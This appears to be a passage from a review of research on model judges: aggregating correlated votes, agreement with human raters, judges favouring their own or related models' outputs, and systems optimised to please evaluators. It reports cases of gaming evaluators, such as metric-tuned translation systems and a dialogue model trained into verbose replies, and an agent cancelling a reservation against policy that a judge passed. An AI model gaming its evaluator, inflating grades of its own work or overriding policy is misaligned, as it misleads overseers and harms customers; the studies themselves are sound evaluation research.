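If eight of ten model judges call a passage relevant to a user's question, but the eight share training data or react to the same phrasing, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent votes would be. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (August 2026) explains how to estimate this dependence from the votes alone and account for it when combining them.

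The method uses an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose neighbouring parts influence one another. Each judge's vote $J_i$ is 0 or 1, and so is the true label $Y$. The model gives every judge a parameter $h_i$ and every pair of judges a parameter $W_{ij}$ for their tendency to vote together:

$$P(J \mid Y=y) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i h_i^{(y)}J_i + \sum_{i<j}W_{ij}^{(y)}J_iJ_j\right)$$

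The algorithm starts with a guess at the parameters and uses the votes to estimate the probability that each item's true label is 1. It then re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities and repeats both steps. It needs no human labels, although the researchers used reference labels afterwards to measure accuracy.

In the simpler version, the pair parameters are the same for both labels, so they cancel in the comparison between labels. The decision is then a weighted vote whose weights account for the correlations. The fuller version lets the pair parameters depend on the true label.

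Balasubramanian's *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example where dependence between judges matters. Of three judges, the second and third tend to agree when the true label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. If both vote 1, their agreement is therefore partly evidence for 0, which a majority vote can't take into account.

The table gives the accuracy of a panel of ten judges under each rule.

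| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best version of Amazon's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The gains over the weighted vote are 7 to 10 percentage points (Amazon Science's figures of 9% to 14% are relative improvements). That is large for a method that needs no new judges, though picking the best version for each task somewhat inflates the gains. Kohli found that the rule for combining votes hardly matters, but tested established methods on different tasks, so the two results could both be right.

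The method's main weakness is that it relies only on the judges' votes. It can give less weight to a group that votes together when other judges behave differently, but it can't detect a systematic error that all ten share.

### Pictures, job applications and jokes

People's ratings are also imperfect, and the published comparison between a judge and people isn't always the right one. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a chatbot on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results. To check its scores, three people from the researchers' lab rated 54 results per task without knowing GPT-5's scores or which model had helped.

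| Task | GPT-5 and the average of three raters | GPT-5 and one rater (estimated) | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.575 | 0.44 | 0.387 |
| Messages to an employer | 0.171 | 0.12 | 0.280 |
| Acronyms | 0.156 | 0.11 | 0.226 |
| **Average** | **0.301** | **0.22** | **0.298** |

Morabito and colleagues conclude from the first and last columns that GPT-5 agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But only the first of those columns uses an averaged rating. The middle column corrects for this with the Spearman-Brown formula. After the correction, GPT-5 still does slightly better than a person on pictures, where there is a target to compare with, but only about half as well as a person on the other tasks.

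The samples are small. With 54 messages, a measured correlation of 0.171 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The judge's instructions for the messages also included the full job advertisement, while the raters' page showed only the message, which may explain some of the disagreement.

People find different things funny, so low agreement on the acronyms doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was wrong. Even a perfect judge of the raters' shared taste would have a correlation of only about 0.68 with the three raters' average score.

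Another problem is that human ratings of a chatbot can partly reflect its reputation. In the main experiment, some participants read that their chatbot was a better model than it really was, and others read that it was a worse one. Before using it, the first group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average and the second group at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. Blind raters, like the three who checked GPT-5, avoid this problem because they don't know which chatbot they are rating.

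### Safety research proposals

Expert judgment is harder to replace when nobody knows the right answer yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs and keeps only labels the researchers were strongly confident in.

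The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time. On 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The labels may be weak too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter also pointed out that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. The test measures which project researchers prefer rather than which would produce better results, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. No evidence suggests this explains Fable 5's score, but the test could not detect it.

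Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that human labels introduce human bias into the assessment of judges. Their alternative, SAGE, draws on axioms of rational choice instead of human labels. Such a test can show that a judge is inconsistent, which is a good reason to distrust it, but a consistent judge may still be wrong.

### A judge that repeats itself

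In a customer service test, model judges were much more consistent than accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, in which an AI agent serves an airline passenger or a shopper and can change the company's database. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. A real company has no such answer key, so it might ask a model to read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded.

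Im had GPT-4.1-mini judge every conversation twice. Its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's state-based scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. In one of them, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that airline policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the exchange ended politely, and the judge passed the conversation.

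The 98.2% is less impressive than it looks because the judge passed about 95% of conversations, and two unrelated judges that each did so would agree about 90% of the time. The judge's agreement with the benchmark was barely above the 53% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.07. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges, warns that most checks of judges rely on raw agreement and so overstate how well the judges tell good outputs from bad.

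State-based scoring also makes mistakes, so Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 of the conversations, without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with their final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, and how many of 11 forbidden database changes each evaluator let through.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Forbidden changes passed |
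|---|---|---|
| State-based scoring | 81.8% | 0 of 11 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 11 of 11 |
| Passing every conversation | 56.8% | 11 of 11 |

The simple rule checks only whether the agent changed the database and whether the task called for a change. It has an advantage over the judges because it takes the second fact from the benchmark's answer key, which neither judge saw. A company could write down whether each type of request calls for a change.

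GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly a better judge than GPT-4.1-mini, so part of the problem was the weaker model. Adding the company's policy to Sol's prompt helped it catch all 11 forbidden changes, but it also marked 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct as failures, up from 11 without the policy.

The human labels are least certain on whether the agent followed the policy. Even after the two annotators discussed their criteria and labelled the conversations again, their kappa was only 0.31. They settled their remaining disagreements together. Calling every conversation compliant matched their final labels 68.8% of the time, more often than any evaluator did. With labels this uncertain, the test can't establish which evaluator judges compliance best.

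A model judge can agree with people almost as often as it agrees with itself. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents follow written instructions for a task, using a judge to decide whether the agent met each of many specific requirements. On 941 of these decisions, two runs of a GPT-5.5 judge differed from each other 3.3% of the time, and the judge differed from people 3.4% to 3.6% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.90. The decisions all concern the work of one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, but they suggest that a strong judge can agree closely with people when the question is broken into specific requirements.

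## When the judge grades itself or a similar model

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family bias is the same tendency when scoring outputs from related or similar models, such as others from the same developer.

A judge may score its own answers above a rival's because they are better, so the higher score alone doesn't show bias. Suppose the judge gives its own answers an average of 85 and the rival's 75. If people give them 80 and 70, the judge scores both sets five points too high but agrees with people about the gap. If people give both sets 75, the judge has favoured its own by ten points. To detect self-preference, a researcher therefore needs the judge's scores for its own and other models' answers, and another evaluator's scores for the same answers.

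### Separating bias from quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models as the outside standard and called its verdicts gold judgments. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers, minus the share that the panel awards to them. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, and the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time. The DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, which gives no sign of favouritism. However, the panel agreed with people on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

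The DBG score may also overstate bias in weak judges. It was 41.7 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the smallest, and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But a judge that guessed would choose its own answers half the time. If those answers deserved to win 8% of comparisons, guessing alone would produce a DBG score of 42 points. The smallest Qwen model's answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B, so its score may reflect poor judgment more than bias.

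A regression with human scores avoids this problem. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, modelled the score that judge $j$ gives to an answer as follows (they also allow for differences between criteria):

$$\text{score}_j = a_j + b_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}] + \text{error}$$

Here $S$ is the human score of the answer, $a_j$ is the judge's leniency, and $b_j$ is how strongly the judge's scores follow human scores. Each bracket is 1 if its description fits the answer and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference and $\lambda_j$ measures family bias. With $a_j = 0$, $b_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

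Nine models, all since superseded, answered 596 prompts and judged the answers. Three trained people also rated every answer on up to six criteria. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from their own model families. These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was also small.

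This method depends on the human ratings. If a judge scores its own answers higher because of a real advantage that the raters miss, the regression treats the difference as bias. The raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from models of other families.

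### Items with a checkable answer

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program can determine the correct verdict. Twelve models from five families wrote code for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and then judged whether each piece of code would pass each test. For the tests that the code had failed, the researchers calculated how often each judge wrongly predicted a pass, and divided its rate for its own code by its rate for unrelated models' code. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows seven of the 12 judges.

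| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high because it caught nearly all of the other models' failures. It passed the same share of its own failures as Claude Haiku did, and a far smaller share than Llama 4 Maverick did. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the 12 judges overall, at 97%, so a judge can be unreliable on its own work even if it is excellent at judging other models.

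Strong models tend to fail in subtle ways that are hard for any judge to spot, which could explain part of the ratio. To check, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, one at a time, on tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code. These estimates are rough because each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

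On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, but only two were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on just 32 failed instructions.

No program can supply the right verdicts for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges. The ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5, and five of the 12 judges graded their own outputs more harshly than those of unrelated models. After a correction for its general strictness, GPT-5's grades for its own outputs were 4.6 points out of 100 too high. It would have come first without those extra points, because it led the majority vote's ranking by 8 points. But the models ranked fourth to sixth were within 1.5 points of one another, so an error of that size would reorder them.

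The five voters included GPT-oss-120B, which is from the same family as GPT-5. When the researchers left it out, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. Including the judge or a model from the same family in the panel used as the standard can therefore hide the bias the panel is supposed to measure.

### Captions and medical answers

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested judges that accept images. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for comparison and once without, for a total of 1.296 million scores. The researchers averaged the scores for each pairing of captioning model and judge. They then rescaled each judge's averages to remove the effect of its leniency, and after that each captioning model's averages to remove the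 effect of its caption quality.

After this correction, all 12 models scored their own captions above average, with and without human captions. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. It gave this caption full marks, while most other judges scored it below their usual level.

With human captions available, self-preference ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. With 12 judges, 3.02 is close to the maximum possible. These values are measured relative to how much the judges' scores for the same writer varied, so if the other judges nearly agreed, a difference of one point out of 100 could produce a value of 3. The results therefore show that self-preference was consistent, but not how large it was in points.

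Newer models had the same tendency in medicine, where researchers use OpenAI's models as judges more than any others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that US doctors had asked while caring for patients. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. The main measure is the average position the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the position given by the model that wrote it. The positions below are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

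| Model | Average position from itself | Average position from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

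Every judge favoured its own model's answers, by 1.22 positions on average. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so some of these preferences may be correct, but they can't all be. The positions in any ranking of eight answers add up to 36, while the positions the models gave their own answers add up to only 27.5. Whatever order the doctors prefer, the models placed their own answers about 1.07 positions too high on average.

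The differences are harder to compare between judges. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one position in its own ranking. It raised them by nearly that much, and its bias might have been larger if its answers had been worse.

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing answers, but scored them 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, presumably because it is a strict marker. A researcher who looked only at the raw scores might conclude that Terra was biased against itself.

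The models also acted as doctors in 200 simulated consultations, with a ninth model playing the patient. Self-preference was lower there, averaging between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and did not clearly change with conversation length.

Family bias seems to have been about as strong as self-preference. Judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. But half of those rankings are of the family's other model, so the average would have been about half as large if judges had favoured only themselves. In one case on LiveCodeBench, family bias was stronger than self-preference. GPT-oss-120B was 6 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models, and 9 times as likely to pass those of GPT-5, which belongs to the same family.

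### Why a judge might prefer its own text

One proposed cause is familiarity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text's words are to a language model, on average. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for it, so a judge that prefers predictable text would also prefer its own. If this were the whole explanation, the bias would disappear when the judge's outputs and other models' outputs had similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open models. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity alone therefore does not explain why judges prefer their own code. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

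Self-recognition fits the code results better. The researchers asked each judge whether it had written an output. For the judge's own code on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised the code and 0.72 when it did not. On IFEval, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09. This doesn't prove that recognition causes leniency. A judge might both pass code and identify it as its own because the code looks right to it.

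The medical study tested the effect of identity by labelling every answer to 200 of the questions with its author's name. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, whereas it should have risen if judges favoured answers because they knew who had written them. The judges seem to respond mostly to something in the text, such as its style or choice of evidence.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same tone. An "attractive" style lowered the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2 and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 3.3 to 1.4. A shared style should make it harder for a judge to tell the answers apart, but DeepSeek-V3 might also have corrected mistakes in the weaker answers, which would change the comparison. The researchers compared embeddings before and after the rewrite to check that the meaning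 was the same, but embeddings can miss a changed number or an added "not".

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations, and the resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' own chat versions each scored higher than their fine-tuned counterparts, although the paper gives conflicting figures for them (10.5 and 2.1 in one place, 6.1 and 7.6 in another). Shared training data probably made the models' answers more alike, so each judge favored its own less.

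The caption study offers similar evidence. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which reuse some of its components or training data. If shared data makes a judge treat another model's text more like its own, the judge would show less self-preference when comparing its own text with that model's, and more family bias against other models.

Length does not consistently explain self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.3 for the longest. In the medical study, judges showed less self-preference on unusually long answers to single questions but more on unusually long consultations. Controlling for length barely changed Spiliopoulou and colleagues' estimates.

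### Models that make the same mistakes

There is a simpler explanation for GPT-5's leniency towards its own code. If a model misunderstands a problem when it writes a program, it may misunderstand it again when it grades the program. In that case, a judge should also be lenient towards any other model with the same misunderstanding, whoever developed that model.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. Its metric, CAPA, uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently. On multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. If two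 models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they would agree on about 65% by chance, so an actual agreement of 75% gives a CAPA of 0.28. If each were right on only half the questions, chance agreement would be about 33%, and the same 75% would give a CAPA of 0.63.

Thirty-nine models answered each of 8,707 difficult questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the chosen options to calculate how similar each model was to each judge. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without a reference answer. Judges accepted a higher share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 across judges.

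Much of that correlation could arise because more accurate models deserve higher scores and are also more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained statistically significant for all of them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on the multiple-choice version (41% versus 51%).

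Goel and colleagues call a judge's preference for similar models affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared errors are enough to produce it, because a judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge and will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. The study found a correlation but did not establish the cause, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

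The researchers then compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, measuring each model's similarity to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. If that trend has continued, a judge from another company offers less protection than it used to.

Later studies support parts of this picture. Pombal and colleagues found that, on items every model had failed, their five main judges agreed with one another more than chance would predict. The correct verdict on all those items was "fail", so the judges must have wrongly passed some of the same ones. Kohli likewise found that a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent judges.

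The evidence on whether better judges are less biased is mixed. In Goel and colleagues' data, similarity usually affected the scores of larger judges less than those of smaller ones, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' result for larger models. But the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench had by far the highest ratio. In the medical study, the more capable OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen models were more biased than their less capable counterparts, and only Google's more capable model was less biased.

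### Translations by people

A judge might also prefer machine-written text in general. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, describe a judge built on GPT-4.1 mini that lists errors in fluency, accuracy and consistency without using a reference translation. The contest's translations included machine translations that a person had corrected and translations that a person had written from scratch.

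FACET ranked the corrected translations first or second in all six language pairs that had them, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 across seven pairs. Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese had both kinds, and in both pairs the corrected translation ranked 1st and the one from scratch ranked 15th.

The judge may be right to rank corrected machine translations above human translations written from scratch. A corrected translation has had a second reader, while one written from scratch may be closer to a first draft, and in the 2025 contest people ranked the human reference only around the middle in three language pairs. Alternatively, the judge may accept translations that follow the source closely, as corrected machine translations tend to, and mark a translator's freer choices as errors. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings when they wrote,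 so they could not tell which explanation was correct.

If people rate both kinds of human translation about equally, FACET's ranking is biased towards machine-like text. Using a judge from another developer might not help, because it could have the same bias.

### What reduces the bias

Hiding the models' names does little to help, since the medical judges favoured their own answers even when the answers were unlabelled. More reasoning doesn't seem to help either. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

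Excluding the judge from the ranking removes self-preference but leaves family bias, so a developer should also exclude models from the judge's family or have a different judge grade them. This matters most with pairwise prompts. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they checked items or gave a single score.

In the caption study, giving judges human captions as references lowered self-preference for some, including GPT-4o (from 1.08 to 0.55), and raised it for others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 1.84 to 2.64). Some of these changes may come from the rescaling, because a reference also changes how much the other judges disagree. References might work better for factual answers like those in Goel and colleagues' study, which did not include references. The judges on LiveCodeBench knew exactly which test the code had to pass, so a precise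 criterion is not enough either, and a judge is unnecessary when a program can run the test.

Using judges from other developers reduces the bias most, but does not eliminate it. A majority vote of five judges from different families, including GPT-5, lowered the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2. Koyama and colleagues' combination of five caption judges also greatly reduced self-preference, but they chose it partly because it had the lowest self-preference on the same captions, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

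A developer can use human ratings of a sample of outputs to estimate the bias and subtract it from the judge's scores, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. The estimate has to come from the same criterion and kind of text as the scores being corrected. In their data, most judges showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries, and the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more on logical correctness than on most other criteria.

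## When systems are optimised to please the evaluator

Researchers usually measure an evaluator's agreement with people on outputs that were not selected for high scores. Developers then use the evaluator to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, or to train a model to score higher. Both uses favour outputs that the evaluator overrates, so the agreement measured beforehand may no longer hold.

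### Picking the best of several outputs

We can treat an evaluator's score as the output's true quality plus an error. Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to the same question:

| | Quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80 | −5 | 75 |
| Answer B | 72 | +11 | 83 |
| Answer C | 60 | +2 | 62 |
| Answer D | 68 | −8 | 60 |
| **Average** | **70** | **0** | **70** |

The evaluator's errors average zero, so it isn't too generous overall. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer gets B, which scores 13 points above average but is only 2 points above average in quality. The other 11 points are error. The best answer, A, is 10 points above average in quality, so the developer gets 20% of the possible gain.

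If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the average gains from keeping the best of $n$ answers are:

$$\text{gain in score} = c_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{gain in quality} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\times\text{gain in score}$$

Here $c_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for eight answers. If both standard deviations are 10 points, the highest-scoring of eight answers gains 20 points in score and 10 in quality. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all answers but only 0.52 across the winners, because the winners' scores lie closer together.

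In this model, quality still rises as $n$ grows, but more slowly than the score. Quality can fall if the evaluator badly overrates a rare kind of output. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless but gets full marks. A test on 200 outputs would probably include none of these. Keeping the highest-scoring of four outputs would select a worthless one about 0.4% of the time, but keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 would do so 63% of the time.

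A judge can also choose answers poorly because it gives them similar scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible gain. Much of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and GPT-5 gave two-thirds of the pairs equal scores.

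When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61% on a separate set of pairs. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures, and the advantage was less reliable with four answers.

### Translation systems tuned to metrics

Some developers use automatic metrics to train translation systems or to choose among candidate translations. To see how this affected the 2025 WMT results, Lavie and colleagues recalculated system-level agreement using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose models and public translation services. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy for 12 of the evaluators.

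| Evaluator | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Control: translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.730 | 0.723 |
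| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

The trained metrics had lost the most accuracy because of the tuned systems. If a system has learned to produce translations that COMET-22 overrates, averaging scores over many passages doesn't remove the error, and COMET-22 ranks that system too high. Developers rarely tune systems to chrF or BERTScore today, so this problem affects those metrics less.

Trained metrics also share errors, because they learn from similar human ratings and often use similar networks. The control in the first row gained more than any other evaluator, even though it is not given the source text. It uses the same underlying network as COMET-22 and was trained on earlier WMT ratings. Tuned systems may therefore have learned to use wording that this kind of network scores highly, regardless of what the source text means.

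Removing the tuned systems barely changed the results for the seven larger model judges, with differences of at most 0.019. One competing system had trained on DeepSeek-V3's scores, but that may not explain DeepSeek-V3's small rise, because Aya Expanse 32B, a less likely target for tuning, rose slightly more. All five small judges did worse, perhaps because the remaining systems were harder to tell apart.

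Tuning explains much of COMET-22's poor performance in 2025. Excluding the tuned systems shrinks its deficit by about three-quarters against YiSi-1 and by half against GPT-4.1.

The system that had trained on DeepSeek-V3's scores was Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion parameters. Its developers also trained it on the metric xCOMET-XXL. As Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report, it came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, yet people placed it considerably below the best systems. That automatic ranking, described by Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, usually combined three trained metrics with two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The scores for four systems translating from English to Estonian show how these evaluators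 could disagree:

| System | xCOMET-XL | Command A judge | GPT-4.1 judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.590 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.577 | 75.2 | 87.9 | 72.2 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.628 | 78.8 | 87.8 | 70.3 |
| Laniqo | 0.602 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 48.6 |

xCOMET-XL prefers the two systems that people liked least. Command A also puts Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while GPT-4.1 ranks the four in the same order as people, though its gap between the middle two is negligible. The four are not a random sample, and the organisers say only that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may explain its drop. It was still a good system for its size, the best in 10 language pairs among small systems built from public data.

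### A judge that chooses the translation

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that uses a model judge to pick its translations. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text and then revised the translation seven times. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared every pair of versions from the same model, in both orders, and the version with the most wins minus losses was selected. Each model's selected version was then compared with all eight of the other model's versions.

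To choose a judge, the team tested several on translations from the 2025 contest, using eight translations of each text. Kendall's tau between Gemini 3.5 Flash's rankings and human scores was 0.22 for English to Chinese and 0.31 for English to Russian. For the best trained metric, working without a reference, the values were 0.05 and 0.09.

Gemini's lead over the best metric is much smaller if only the top choice counts. On the Chinese translations, Gemini picked the one people rated highest 20% of the time, compared with 18% for the best metric and 12.5% for guessing. On the Russian translations, Gemini did so 36% of the time. The contest data also includes translations from systems tuned to metrics, which may have made the trained metrics look worse than they would on translations from other systems.

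The test also differed from the contest, where Gemini had to choose among successive revisions by the same model rather than translations by many systems. Such revisions probably differ less from one another. Gemini had also written half of the candidates, so self-preference could have affected the final choice. Only human ratings of the chosen and rejected translations would show whether using Gemini as the judge improved the entry.

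### Training on a judge's scores

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times. The model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the next line of everyday conversations. A judge built on the same model compared each line with what the person had said, and scored the line on similarity of meaning and completeness of information. The researchers had dropped other criteria, such as style, because the judge's scores on them agreed poorly with people's.

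The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. Two people then compared the model's lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's line 36.5% of the time before training and never after it, whether or not the model reasoned first. The model had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies full of needless detail.

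The failure was partly due to the criterion, since a long reply may contain all the information in the original, but people were choosing the more natural reply. Training directly on the real replies worked much better, with a win rate of 47.25%, or 49.75% when the model also learned to reason in ways that made the real reply easier to predict. Replies as good as the real ones would win about half the time.

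High agreement before training did not prevent the problem in a larger experiment. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the model gpt-oss-120b in place of human raters. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train other models.

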